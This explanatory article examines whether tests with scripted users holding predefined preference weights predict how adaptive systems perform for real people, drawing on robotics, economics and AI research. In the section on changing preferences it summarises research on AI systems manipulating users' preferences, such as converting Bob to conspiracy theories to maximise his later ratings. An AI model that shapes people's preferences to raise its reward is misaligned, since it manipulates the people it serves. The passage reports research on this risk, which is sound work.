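# Do laboratory tests with predefined preferences predict how adaptive autonomous systems perform for real people?

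## Adaptive systems, user preferences and the ways of testing them

An adaptive autonomous system is a machine or program that acts on its own and adjusts its behavior to the person using it. Delivery robots, self-driving cars, learning thermostats and AI assistants can all work this way. For example, one passenger in a self-driving car may want a fast trip and another a smooth one, so the car's software has to work out which the current passenger prefers.

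Developers often check whether an adaptive system works before deploying it in homes and on streets by running it with simulated users whose preferences they defined in advance. Researchers in robotics, software engineering and AI are still studying how far the results hold for real people. The answer depends on who or what plays the user and on which result the developer wants to predict.

### The adaptation loop

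An adaptive system acts, receives feedback, updates its estimate of what the user wants, and acts again on the new estimate. Several of Google's Nest thermostats do this with Auto-Schedule, a feature that builds a heating schedule from people's manual adjustments. According to Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule*, every adjustment goes into the schedule at first, but after the initial learning an adjustment has to recur on more than one day before it counts. If someone then starts getting up half an hour earlier and turns the heat up each morning, the heating will soon come on earlier by itself, but turning it up on one chilly evening won't change the schedule.

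The thermostat registers only turns of its ring and taps in its app, not how comfortable anyone is. If a person feels cold and puts on a jumper, it receives no signal. Any system of this kind therefore depends on a feedback rule, an assumption about how a user's preference leads to complaints, choices or ratings. Google's rule is roughly that a repeated adjustment reflects a lasting preference.

Software engineers usually split the loop into four functions: monitoring, analysing, planning and executing (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*). Most of the time the loop needs no human, and the user steps in only when something is wrong. A system can also adapt to things other than a person's preferences. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that interact with people, gives the example of a robot that lowers its voice in a noisy room, which requires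 no estimate of anybody's taste. Testing becomes hard when the system has to estimate what one particular person wants.

### Preference weights and the utility formula

To plan with its estimate, the system needs it as numbers. The usual form is a set of preference weights, which typically add up to 1 and say how much the user cares about each quality, such as speed or comfort. The system scores every option on every quality, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

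U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, or in short U = Σ wᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ is the option's score, or utility, on quality i, wᵢ is that quality's weight, and the system picks the option with the highest U. Wohlrab and Garlan (2021), in *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe this weighted sum as the common choice in their field. They also name its main assumption, that more of one quality can make up for less of another. This assumption does not hold for a legal safety requirement, which the system must meet regardless of its other scores.

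In *Preference Adaptation*, a 2023 paper about a robot that carries goods around a building, Li, Zhang and colleagues calculate each score by subtracting a cost from ten: uᵢ = 10 − cᵢ. Each private area on the robot's path adds 1 to the privacy cost, so a path through one such area scores 9 for privacy.

For example, a self-driving car might have three possible routes and a passenger who gives speed a weight of 0.5, smoothness 0.3 and scenery 0.2. The scores below are invented.

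| Route | Speed | Smoothness | Scenery | U with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | U with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | U with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, rough road | 9 | 2 | 3 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| Middle road | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Long, scenic road | 3 | 9 | 10 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The middle road scores 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6, the highest of the three, so it is the right route for this passenger.

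The car starts without the passenger's weights. Li and colleagues base their method on the observation that people struggle to put numbers on what they want but readily recognise behaviour they dislike. Suppose the car's first estimate is 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so it takes the short road, and the passenger complains about the bumps. The method then searches for the set of weights closest to the old one whose best route avoids what the passenger rejected. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), who applied the approach to self-driving cars in *User-Driven Adaptation*, also raise the weight of whichever quality the complaint names. If the search moves in steps of 0.1 and measures closeness by the angle between the two sets of weights, the new estimate is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

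With those weights, the system takes the middle road. The passenger stops complaining, so the system stops learning, even though its estimate is still wrong. The passenger's true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On this map the error doesn't change the route, but on another the two sets of weights might lead to different roads. A test can score either the route or the weights, and the same system may do well on one and badly on the other.

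### Why researchers fix preferences in advance

A predefined preference is a set of weights, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that a researcher chooses before the test and treats as the truth the system has to recover. Nobody can observe a real passenger's weights directly, but with predefined weights the researcher can measure exactly how far the system's estimate is from them after each complaint. Li and colleagues tested their delivery robot with predefined weights, which they used as "ground truth" and to generate the complaints.

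Researchers also use simulated users because recruiting real people for every evaluation is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat, as *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) notes. People tire and learn while using one system, which can change how they respond to the next, whereas a simulated user can start each test in exactly the same state. Researchers can also change one trait of a simulated user and keep the rest fixed. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (Balog and Zhai, 2025) gives the example of making a simulated user steadily more patient, which researchers could not do with human volunteers.

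Live tests can also cause harm, because they expose real users to the new version's mistakes. A film recommender's mistake may mean a dull evening, but a mistake by a car or a robot in a crowded corridor could injure someone, so it is better to test these systems with simulated people first.

Even so, predefined preferences are not a good substitute for real people, and the researchers who use them tend to say so. Li and colleagues left testing with real devices and real user feedback to future work. Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, said they ran a study with people because Li and colleagues' evaluation had no direct user interaction.

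### Kinds of test, from scripted users to everyday records

Between a program with fixed weights and a family living with a thermostat lie several intermediate ways of testing. In rough order of closeness to use they are:

1. A scripted user is a program that gives feedback from a predefined preference by a fixed rule. The system under test is real, while the experimenter has supplied everything about the person.
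2. A language-model user is a language model instructed to play the user. It can respond freely to whatever the system does, but its goal usually comes from the experimenter's instructions, and the test assumes that it asks, loses patience and accepts work much as people would.
3. A role-play participant is a real person who acts out a goal or preference that the experimenter assigned. The confusion and the impatience are real; the wish is borrowed, and the experimenter has to assume that people pursue a borrowed wish as they would their own.
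4. In an own-preference study, people judge the system by what they themselves want. The tastes are real, but the setting often is not: the 20 participants whom Zhang and colleagues recruited watched videos of simulated drives lasting 40 to 80 seconds, and nobody was late for anything.
5. A field experiment takes place in people's ordinary surroundings, and chance decides who gets the system. Wants, setting and consequences are all real, which leaves the assumption that the people who took part, and the period they took part in, resemble the rest.
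6. Records of everyday use come from people who have the system anyway. Nothing is staged, but with no chance assignment the analyst has to assume what would have happened without the system.

This order reflects how real the user is, regardless of how real the machine is. A test can have a scripted user send complaints to a physical robot, or have a real person rate a car simulated in a game engine. Some tests use only a stored set of questions and approved answers. Balog and Zhai count these as a simple form of user simulation, because the scoring assumes a fixed idea of what a user wants.

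Records of everyday use, the last item on the list, are not always the best evidence. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) calls online evaluation, with real users in a real-world setting, arguably the most reliable method, and that seems right for finding out how people are getting on with an existing product. But Balog and Zhai point out that usage logs cover only the version that was running when they were recorded. Such logs cannot show how the same people would have reacted to faster replies or a different way of learning. A developer comparing three designs before releasing a product has no usage logs to consult.

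### What a test might predict

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts the outcome that matters in use. The idea comes from psychological testing, where an investigator gives people a test, later measures the outcome of interest independently, and checks whether the two correlate. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the idea to AI, where it means how well an evaluation score predicts performance in deployment.

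A test's predictive validity depends on the outcome being predicted. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 language models on four well-known tests of common sense and on eight other tasks that require the same sort of unstated knowledge. The common-sense scores were consistently informative about performance on two of the eight tasks, one on people's false beliefs and one on the physical plausibility of events, but gave little information about which models would recognise sarcasm.

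People evaluating adaptive systems may want to know the level of performance, the ranking of rival systems, or the outcome for a particular person. A company that has promised its customers a 90% success rate needs to know the level, while an engineer choosing between three designs needs only the ranking.

A test can easily predict the ranking of systems correctly but their success rates wrongly, or the reverse. If three systems succeed 90, 80 and 70% of the time with simulated users but 60, 50 and 40% with people, the test overestimates every success rate by 30 percentage points and still ranks the systems correctly. If the rates are instead 71, 70 and 69% with simulated users and 69, 70 and 71% with people, every estimate is within two points, but the ranking is reversed.

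Robotics researchers have encountered both cases and measure them separately. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) proposed using the correlation between simulated and real scores to measure how well a simulation predicts reality. Where that correlation is low, researchers cannot tell whether a change that helps in simulation will help or hurt in reality. The first trio of systems has a correlation of 1 despite a constant error of 30 points, because correlation does not detect constant errors. The second trio has a correlation of −1, but anyone who trusted the test would have lost at most two percentage points. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the correlation is unstable when systems perform about equally well in reality.

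Some teams therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation, as *SimFoundry* (2026) does alongside the correlation. To calculate it, they find the largest real-world gap between each system and any other that the simulation ranked on the wrong side of it, then average these gaps over all systems. For the second trio, the gaps are 2, 1 and 2 points, an average of about 1.7, so the wrong order hardly matters.

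There is some reason to expect a crude test to rank systems more accurately than it measures how well each one performs. Balog and Zhai argue that a simulation need not be perfect to be useful. They cite search-engine tests, where the human judgements are always incomplete but the engines' ranking tends not to change much as a result. This argument holds if the test errs by about the same amount for every system, but not if the errors favour one of them. For instance, a simulated user that complains promptly about every fault makes a system that learns only from complaints look better than it is, so the ranking may be wrong too.

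The outcome for a particular person is even harder to predict. If a test forecasts that 70% of passengers will be satisfied, and 70% are, the forecast is correct overall but doesn't identify which passengers will be dissatisfied. That is a large omission for a system whose main selling point is that it fits the individual.

Zhou and colleagues grade simulated users separately on whether the simulator ranks AI agents in the same order as real users' reactions do, whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user sticks to the goals, demands and manner of the person it represents. The group score measures behaviour, so it is not quite a forecast of success rates. They compared six simulators on the same 351 real sessions, and none came first on all three measures. The simulator that ranked the agents best came fourth on group behaviour and tied for fourth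 on faithfulness to individuals.

One of their replays shows how a simulation can miss an individual's preferences. A beginner wanted to start a YouTube channel made entirely with free AI tools, and in the real session settled on alternate history as the topic. The simulated user chose internet mysteries instead, then asked for a matching name, logo and banner. Two earlier scoring methods gave the replay the maximum score for keeping to the user's goal.

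## What a predefined preference assumes, and when a result carries over

The beginner in that replay settled on alternate history during the conversation, and may have had no topic in mind before it. A researcher who writes down a user's preference before a test assumes that there is one to write down. Tests with scripted users usually rest on five assumptions:

1. The preference exists before the interaction begins.
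2. It stays the same throughout.
3. It has the mathematical form that the system uses, which is usually a weighted sum.
4. It reaches the system through a feedback rule that the experimenter knows.
5. The system does not change it.

All five assumptions are true of a scripted user because the experimenter wrote the program. A real person can violate any of them, though that doesn't always invalidate the test.

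### Preferences that people form along the way

Psychologists have long doubted that people already have a complete set of preferences. In the early 1970s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered pairs of bets to gamblers at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. In a typical pair, one bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Each gambler chose a bet, and later named the lowest price they would sell each bet for. They chose the two bets about equally often, but Slovic reports in *The Construction of Preference* that 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

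According to Slovic, people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it imprecisely for the odds, while people who choose between bets give the odds more weight. In another experiment, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would pick it.

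According to Slovic, people give more weight to the most important quality when they choose between options than when they rate or price them. This matters for any system that learns preference weights. A car that learns from a passenger's choices between routes could arrive at different weights than one that learns from the same passenger's ratings, and it would be hard to say which weights were the true ones.

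Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible objections and designed an experiment to address them, but still found reversals. Later researchers eliminated the reversals only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic also applies the theory mainly to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. Someone who has taken the same two roads to work for a year has had plenty of repetition and feedback and probably knows which road they prefer, but someone getting into a driverless car for the first time may not know what they prefer.

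Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. The researchers went through ten features, such as neckline and material. Every participant was unsure about at least one feature and asked for examples or an explanation. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

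The team also built a simulated shopper that starts out aware of only a few of its preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start. When it had to talk to the shopper, who then picked from its five recommendations, the shopper chose the right item only 27.6% of the time. Also, if a simulated user can answer any question, the agent's best strategy is to ask as much as possible at the outset, which is the wrong habit to encourage.

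Even this shopper has fixed preferences, which it gradually becomes aware of. The low score therefore reflects how hard it is to help people who don't yet know their preferences, and helping people who haven't yet formed any could be even harder.

### Preferences that change, and systems that change them

People's preferences also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. In at least one user study, participants changed their stated weights during the study.

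A test with fixed weights favours systems that learn quickly and then stop. Suppose the passenger in the earlier route example goes on holiday and their weights for speed, smoothness and scenery become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The scenic road now scores 8.3 and the middle road 6.0, but a car that has stopped learning will stay on the middle road. In a test with a scripted user whose weights never change, that car still gets full marks, and a car that keeps trying other roads only loses points.

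The problem is worse if the system itself causes the change. Usually, a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each step from situation s to situation s′ through action a. Carroll and colleagues instead write R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the person's state of mind, and allow the system's actions to change θ.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes this at first and scores the first showing −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later showing +100, so the total is positive by the third. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each given in his state of mind at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

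A test with a scripted Bob would not reveal this problem. His preference is fixed, so he scores every showing of a conspiracy theory at −100, and a system trained on his scores will avoid showing them. With a real Bob, whose preference can change, a system using the same learning method could learn to show them.

Judging the system by the person's original preference doesn't solve the problem either. Another of the paper's characters, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that pushes him into poetry scores well against his original preference but leaves him miserable. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Scoring a system against a preference fixed at the start is, in effect, choosing one of them. They found that each of the eight either risks encouraging influence the person may not want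 or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences people if their preferences develop differently with it than they would with a system that does nothing. A scripted user with fixed weights cannot reveal such a difference, but experiments on people can. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which collects some of these experiments, describes a randomised study before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

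In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of this gap seems to come from people who warmed to human listeners, because 69.6% of participants in one experiment and 63.2% in the other had chosen the AI beforehand. The short conversation shifted a preference that a scripted user would have kept.

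The researchers asked about future choices right after the conversation, so the effect might have faded later. But Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people chatted with an AI every day. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, though only when the conversations turned personal. This kind of influence is probably a bigger concern for chatbots than for a robot that carries parcels around a building, because the robot has few ways to change how much people value privacy.

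### Preferences and feedback that don't fit the formula

A weighted sum cannot express every reasonable preference. Suppose one road scores 9 for speed and 1 for smoothness, another scores 1 and 9, and a third scores 4 on both. A passenger who can't bear a very slow ride or a very rough one takes the third road. No weights that add up to 1 will produce that choice, because the third road's weighted score is always 4 and one of the other two always scores at least 5. A scripted user whose complaints come from a weighted sum never ranks the third road first, so the test cannot reveal a system's inability to learn this preference.

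The feedback rule can be wrong even if the weights are right. Some people complain only about what is bothering them, while others choose their feedback to teach the system. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a learner designed for teaching that gets ordinary feedback always does worse than one designed for ordinary feedback that gets teaching. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the usual models of feedback are too simple and that researchers need models that vary by person and context and change over time.

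*TellOnce* (2026), a paper on correcting AI coding agents, compares simulated corrections with real ones. It uses 790 moments collected from five AI researchers' interactions, and the researchers had made a correction in 357 of them. The simulated feedback matched the preference behind the real correction about two-thirds of the time.

Improving the feedback rule usually helps, but a rule that is nearly right can still lead to a badly wrong estimate of the preference. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred preference, but that under some further assumptions the error in the preference is at most proportional to the error in the model. In the paper's experiments, the inferred preferences consistently improved as the assumed model came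 closer to people's actual behaviour.

### When a ranking carries over

A laboratory result can survive even if some of these assumptions are false. Let V(s, u) be the performance of system s with user u, for instance the share of trips on which a car takes the right road. To compare systems A and B, the researcher averages the difference between them over all the scripted users, and would like to know the same average for real users:

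D_scripted = average of V(A, u) − V(B, u) over scripted users

D_real = average of V(A, u) − V(B, u) over real users

The laboratory ranking carries over if D_scripted and D_real have the same sign. For example, if A beats B by 4 points in the laboratory and by 1 point with people, the engineer who chose A made the right choice.

Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, draw a similar distinction for experiments in political science. An effect has sign-congruent external validity if it has the same sign in different settings, and exact external validity if it also has the same size. Predicting levels requires more than either, because the average of V(s, u) has to match for each system, not just the difference between the averages.

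V also has to mean the same thing in both places. Slough and Tyson show that two studies can disagree only because they measured different things or made different comparisons, and that adding studies can make this problem worse. So to check whether a ranking carries over, the researcher needs an outcome that both kinds of user can supply, such as complaints per trip, rather than the system's distance from the true weights.

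A small example shows how a ranking can flip. On each of 50 trips, a car can take one of two roads, and the passenger prefers one of them. Systems A and B both start on the wrong road. A switches roads after any complaint. After every three trips, B switches if it received two or more complaints during them.

With a passenger who never errs, A gets only the first trip wrong, so it is right on 49 of 50 trips, or 98%. B gets the whole first block wrong, so it is right on 47, or 94%.

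Now suppose each trip has a 20% chance of wrong feedback, meaning that the passenger stays silent on the wrong road or complains on the right one. Whichever road A has just taken, it then has an 80% chance of taking the right one next. Since A always takes the wrong road on the first trip, it takes the right road on an expected 49 × 0.8 = 39.2 of the 50 trips, or 78.4%.

B makes the correct decision if at least two of the three signals in a block are correct, which has a probability of 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896. B is therefore expected to be right on 47 × 0.896 = 42.1 trips, or 84.2%, so it now ranks above A. B would already overtake A with just under 5% of the feedback wrong.

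The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Suppose instead that a quiet passenger complains about the wrong road only half the time but never about the right one. A then needs two trips on average to get a complaint, while B needs two blocks, so A's lead grows.

| Passenger | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 98% | 94% |
| Gives wrong feedback one time in five | 78.4% | 84.2% |
| Misses half the complaints, never complains wrongly | 96% | 88% |

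Real passengers would probably be a mixture. If some never err and the rest are wrong one time in five, A does better on average as long as more than about 59% of passengers never err. B would still suit the rest better, and they could be a large minority.

Researchers can look for such reversals by varying the scripted user's error rate. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), on teaching skills to simulated agents, varies the error rate for its own method and reports that performance fell significantly once more than half of the feedback was wrong. Testing two systems this way would show the error rates at which their ranking changes, but researchers would still need to find out how often real people make mistakes.

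### Testing a learner on its own assumptions

In the two-road example, system A treats every complaint as correct, and the passenger who never errs makes only correct complaints. The test therefore confirms an assumption the experimenter built into both the system and the user. Much the same is true of Li and colleagues' delivery-robot test, which used preference weights both to generate the complaints and to interpret them.

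Mathematicians call this an inverse crime. The term comes from inverse problems, which involve working backwards from measurements to their cause, such as finding an object's shape from the waves it reflects. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) defines it as using the same model, or nearly the same one, both to create artificial data and to interpret them. David Colton and Rainer Kress, who coined the phrase, warned that the answer then comes out right for trivial reasons.

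Wirgin thinks the warning goes too far. In one of his examples, a researcher tries to locate a mirror from a single reflected wave. Even when the same model generates and interprets the data, infinitely many positions fit equally well, and the researcher needs a second wave of a different frequency to tell them apart. A circular test can therefore show that the data don't determine the answer. The passenger example in the first section is similar. The car settled on weights that fitted the complaints but were wrong, and the researcher could see this only by knowing the true weights.

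Researchers who reconstruct images of the body's interior from electrical measurements treat the circular test as a first check. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* recommends it for finding faults in a program. The next step is to generate the data with an independent model. For an adaptive system, that could mean simulating a user whose complaints follow thresholds instead of weights, or who complains more when in a hurry. Some researchers have begun to compare such rules. For example, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) used two rules for how people choose, both to generate preferences and to learn from them, and also tested the rules on human choices.

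The defence that circular testing distorts scores but not rankings holds only in some cases. *Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) argues that producing its artificial data differently might lower the quality of all the results without changing which training method did best, and this is what happened when the amount of blur in the images varied. The defence fails in the two-road example, because wrong complaints hurt A much more than B.

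### The case for assigned preferences

Experimental economists assign preferences to participants using a method that Vernon Smith set out in the 1970s and called induced value. The experimenter gives a participant a table of cash payments, for example $5 for the first unit of an imaginary good, $3 for the second and $1 for the third. If the price is $2, anyone who wants more money should buy two units. The experimenter then knows what each participant wants without having to ask. Smith (1976), in *Experimental economics*, argued that studying suitably motivated people in this way could help to develop and test theories of the wider economy.

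In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, Smith (1980) also described how this control can fail. People may find the task tiring, enjoy it as a game, or care how much others earn. Smith's remedies were to pay a small commission on each trade, keep payments private, and make the rewards large compared with the effort. He wrote that asking people to act as if the profits were real can still be informative, but the results are more likely to depend on who runs the experiment and who takes part.

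Participants in these experiments can still behave unexpectedly. Smith reports two markets, with 27 and 47 participants, in which demand rose from one trading period to the next. According to the theory, prices should have stayed below the level that balances supply and demand. But traders came to expect rising prices, and late in the second experiment only 3 of 13 deals were below that level. Because Smith had assigned everyone's values, he could calculate the balancing price and see that the prediction had failed.

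A scripted user produces no such surprises, because the experimenter has written its behaviour as well as its preference. Smith's defence therefore supports paying real people to pursue an assigned preference more than it supports replacing them with a program. An evaluator could pay passengers 5 cents for each point of speed, 3 for smoothness and 2 for scenery, and let them complain however they liked. In the first section's example, the middle road would earn them 66 cents and the short one 57. The evaluator would know the true weights and still get human feedback, including mistakes and times when passengers say nothing. But the evaluator would not learn how much those passengers mind a bumpy road when nobody is paying them.

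When critics called experiments unrealistic, Smith asked whether the missing feature was part of the theory being tested, and whether any field data suggested that it made a difference. By these standards, a scripted user is enough to test whether a program can recover fixed weights from accurate complaints, but not whether passengers will be happier with the car. That depends on how people form, change and express their preferences, and there is evidence that all three can differ from the script. Smith held that only further testing can show whether a laboratory finding holds in other environments.

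The evidence on constructed and changing preferences casts doubt on the idea that a recovered set of weights is what a person really wants, especially when the choice is unfamiliar or the system is persuasive. But it doesn't excuse a system that cannot learn even from a perfectly consistent user. Saracay and colleagues make a similar point about their simulated shoppers, who are easier to help than real ones because they never forget or revise a preference. The language models still served them badly. A developer can reasonably reject a design that fails outright under such easy conditions, but a small difference between two working designs is weaker evidence. Someone who rejected B for scoring four points below A would have picked the worse system for passengers who give wrong feedback one time in five.

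## Scripted users in simulation, and what changes when people replace them

The delivery-robot experiment by Li and colleagues, which used scripted users, is small enough to follow step by step. It uncovered some faults that a test with people would probably have missed.

### The delivery robot

In the simulation, a robot carries goods across a building, mapped as a 10-by-10 grid, for a user who cares about safety, efficiency and privacy. Each stretch of the robot's path adds 1 to the safety penalty if it is full of obstacles, 0.5 if it has some and 0.1 if it is clear. Passing through private places adds to the privacy penalty, and the efficiency penalty is the number of stretches.

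When the user rejects a place on its path, the robot updates its estimate by the method outlined in the first section, which has four steps:

1. List the candidate weights at intervals of 0.05. There are 171 combinations in which each weight is at least 0.05 and the three add up to 1.
2. Find the best path for each candidate, and discard every candidate whose path goes through a rejected place.
3. From the rest, choose the candidate most similar to the old weights.
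4. If there is a tie, choose the candidate whose path is closest to the old one, measured by the area between the two paths.

The method measures the similarity of two sets of weights, p and q, by the angle between them:

similarity = Σ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σpᵢ² × √Σqᵢ²)

A similarity of 1 means the weights are in the same proportions. In one of the paper's examples, the robot starts with weights of 0.2 for safety, 0.3 for efficiency and 0.5 for privacy, which send it through the obstacles in the middle of the map. When the user rejects a place there, the weights become 0.25, 0.2 and 0.55. The new weights have a similarity of 0.98 to the old ones, and the robot switches to a path with fewer obstacles.

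Choosing the nearest candidate makes sense if people's preferences change in small steps, as they did in research on taxi drivers that Li and colleagues cite. But a robot's first guess about a new user could be wrong by any amount.

In the main experiment, the scripted user compares the robot's path with the ideal path for its predefined preference and complains about the first place where they differ. In one run, the true weights are 0.50 for safety, 0.40 for efficiency and 0.10 for privacy, but the robot starts with 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, almost all of it on privacy. The first complaint raises the similarity between the two sets of weights only from 0.23 to 0.28, because the method changes the robot's weights as little as it can. After the third complaint, the robot's weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the similarity is 0.93.

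The learning stops there, as it did for the car in the first section, because both sets of weights produce the same path on this map. The privacy weight is still three times too high. Li and colleagues note that a new destination or a moved obstacle could prompt further complaints and bring the weights closer to their true values.

Other researchers have found that a system can identify a user's preferences without satisfying them. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, examined an earlier benchmark in which an AI system learns how simulated users like their summaries and emails written. They gave each copy of the system a different subset of a user's true preferences, then checked whether the copies that knew more also wrote better. The correlation was below 0.5, partly because the measure of writing quality was crude. It counted the edits needed to turn one text into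 another, and this count could vary widely even between texts written to the same preferences.

### What the robot experiment found

Because the user was a program, Li and colleagues could start the robot from all 171 sets of weights. With true weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, almost every starting point reached a similarity above 0.8 within three complaints. They also measured how much better the robot's path became for the user:

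gain = (score of new path − score of old path) / score of best path

All three scores use the user's true weights. At 14 of the 171 starting points, the first update gave the user a worse path than before. After three updates, no starting point showed a loss, and 109 showed a gain of more than 0.33.

The experiment used two predefined preferences, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and the paper's text and captions are inconsistent about which one some of these gains belong to. The text attributes the 14 setbacks to the second preference and gives as an example an update from (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) to (0.2, 0.05, 0.75), which it describes as a move away from the true preference. By the paper's own formula, that update moves very slightly towards (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), while its similarity to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) falls from 0.44 to 0.39. The setbacks may therefore belong to the first preference. In either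 case, the method's estimate sometimes gets worse before it improves.

Li and colleagues describe the gain as an improvement of roughly one-third, but that fraction depends on an arbitrary choice in the scoring, so it doesn't mean that users would be a third happier. Each quality's score is ten minus a cost. If the best path scores 5 and the updates add 1.65 points, the gain is 0.33. If scores were twenty minus the cost instead, the best path would score 15 and the same improvement would give a gain of 0.11.

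The scripted user's feedback is also unusually helpful. It always objects again if an objection leads to a worse path, whereas a real person might switch the robot off. It can identify the first wrong turn only because it has the ideal path to compare against. A real person is more likely to object later, when the robot rolls into the bedroom, or to reject a place that the ideal path also goes through. If they reject such a place, the second step of the method discards the true weights, along with all others that produce paths through it.

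Li and colleagues also let the scripted user say which qualities matter more, for example that privacy is much more important than safety. This cut the time for an update from about 35 seconds to 1, and starting points that had needed two or three complaints now needed one. The scripted rankings were always true, but a person who ranked the qualities carelessly could steer the search away from the right answer.

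Li and colleagues call their case study theoretical, but they found partial support for its results in data from DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company whose drivers kept adjusting their preferences to earn more efficiently. The data support the idea that preferences change, but they offer little evidence about whether people would complain as the scripted users do.

### Scripted users with faults

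Researchers can program faults into a scripted user. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests that use such users for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number for each step, and it serves the same purpose as the preference weights in the robot experiment. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the program is never given the reward. A teacher compares two short clips of its behavior, and the program estimates the reward from the teacher's choices.

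A flawless scripted teacher adds up the true reward in each clip and picks the clip with the higher total. To make the teacher less reliable, Lee and colleagues used a standard formula for noisy choices, the Bradley–Terry model. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards of clips A and B, then:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R_A − R_B)))

The number β sets how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as β grows the better clip wins more and more reliably. The benchmark has five faults:

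| Fault | What the script does | Setting in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Chooses by the formula above | β = 1, so a clip that is one point better wins 73% of the time |
| Short-sightedness | Gives less weight to earlier steps | Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the next, so one ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward | A minimum total |
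| Calling a tie | Rates the clips equal if their totals are close | A minimum difference |
| Mistakes | Gives the opposite of the intended answer | One answer in ten |

Noise mostly causes wrong answers when two clips are close in quality, because at β = 1 a clip that is five points better is chosen more than 99% of the time. Mistakes cause wrong answers just as often when the right answer is obvious as when the clips are close.

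Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Neither method had information about which fault the scripted teacher had, so the test is less circular than one in which the learner shares its user's assumptions. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from teachers whose answers were all correct, but often did badly when teachers could give wrong answers. On hard tasks such as making a four-legged robot walk, a teacher who skipped questions or declared ties was more useful than one who always picked a winner, so a person who declines to answer may also help the system learn.

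The researchers tested one fault at a time, and they acknowledge that perhaps no single fault matches how people behave. All five faults also concern how accurately a teacher reports a fixed reward, so none describes a teacher who wants something other than that reward, or who comes to want something else halfway through.

### Fixed preferences in recent work

Scripted preferences remain common in 2026. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts B-Pref's simulated user errors to robots that learn from yes-or-no feedback. Its script scores each clip, approves those above a threshold, and sometimes flips the answer to simulate a mistake.

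*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) addresses a harder problem, in which some teachers are reliable, some answer at random and some deliberately give the wrong answer. It models these teachers with the same formula as B-Pref, setting β to 1, 0 or −1 respectively. It generates the preferences artificially so that the correct ranking and each teacher's type are known. With people, nobody could be sure which teachers were trying to mislead the system.

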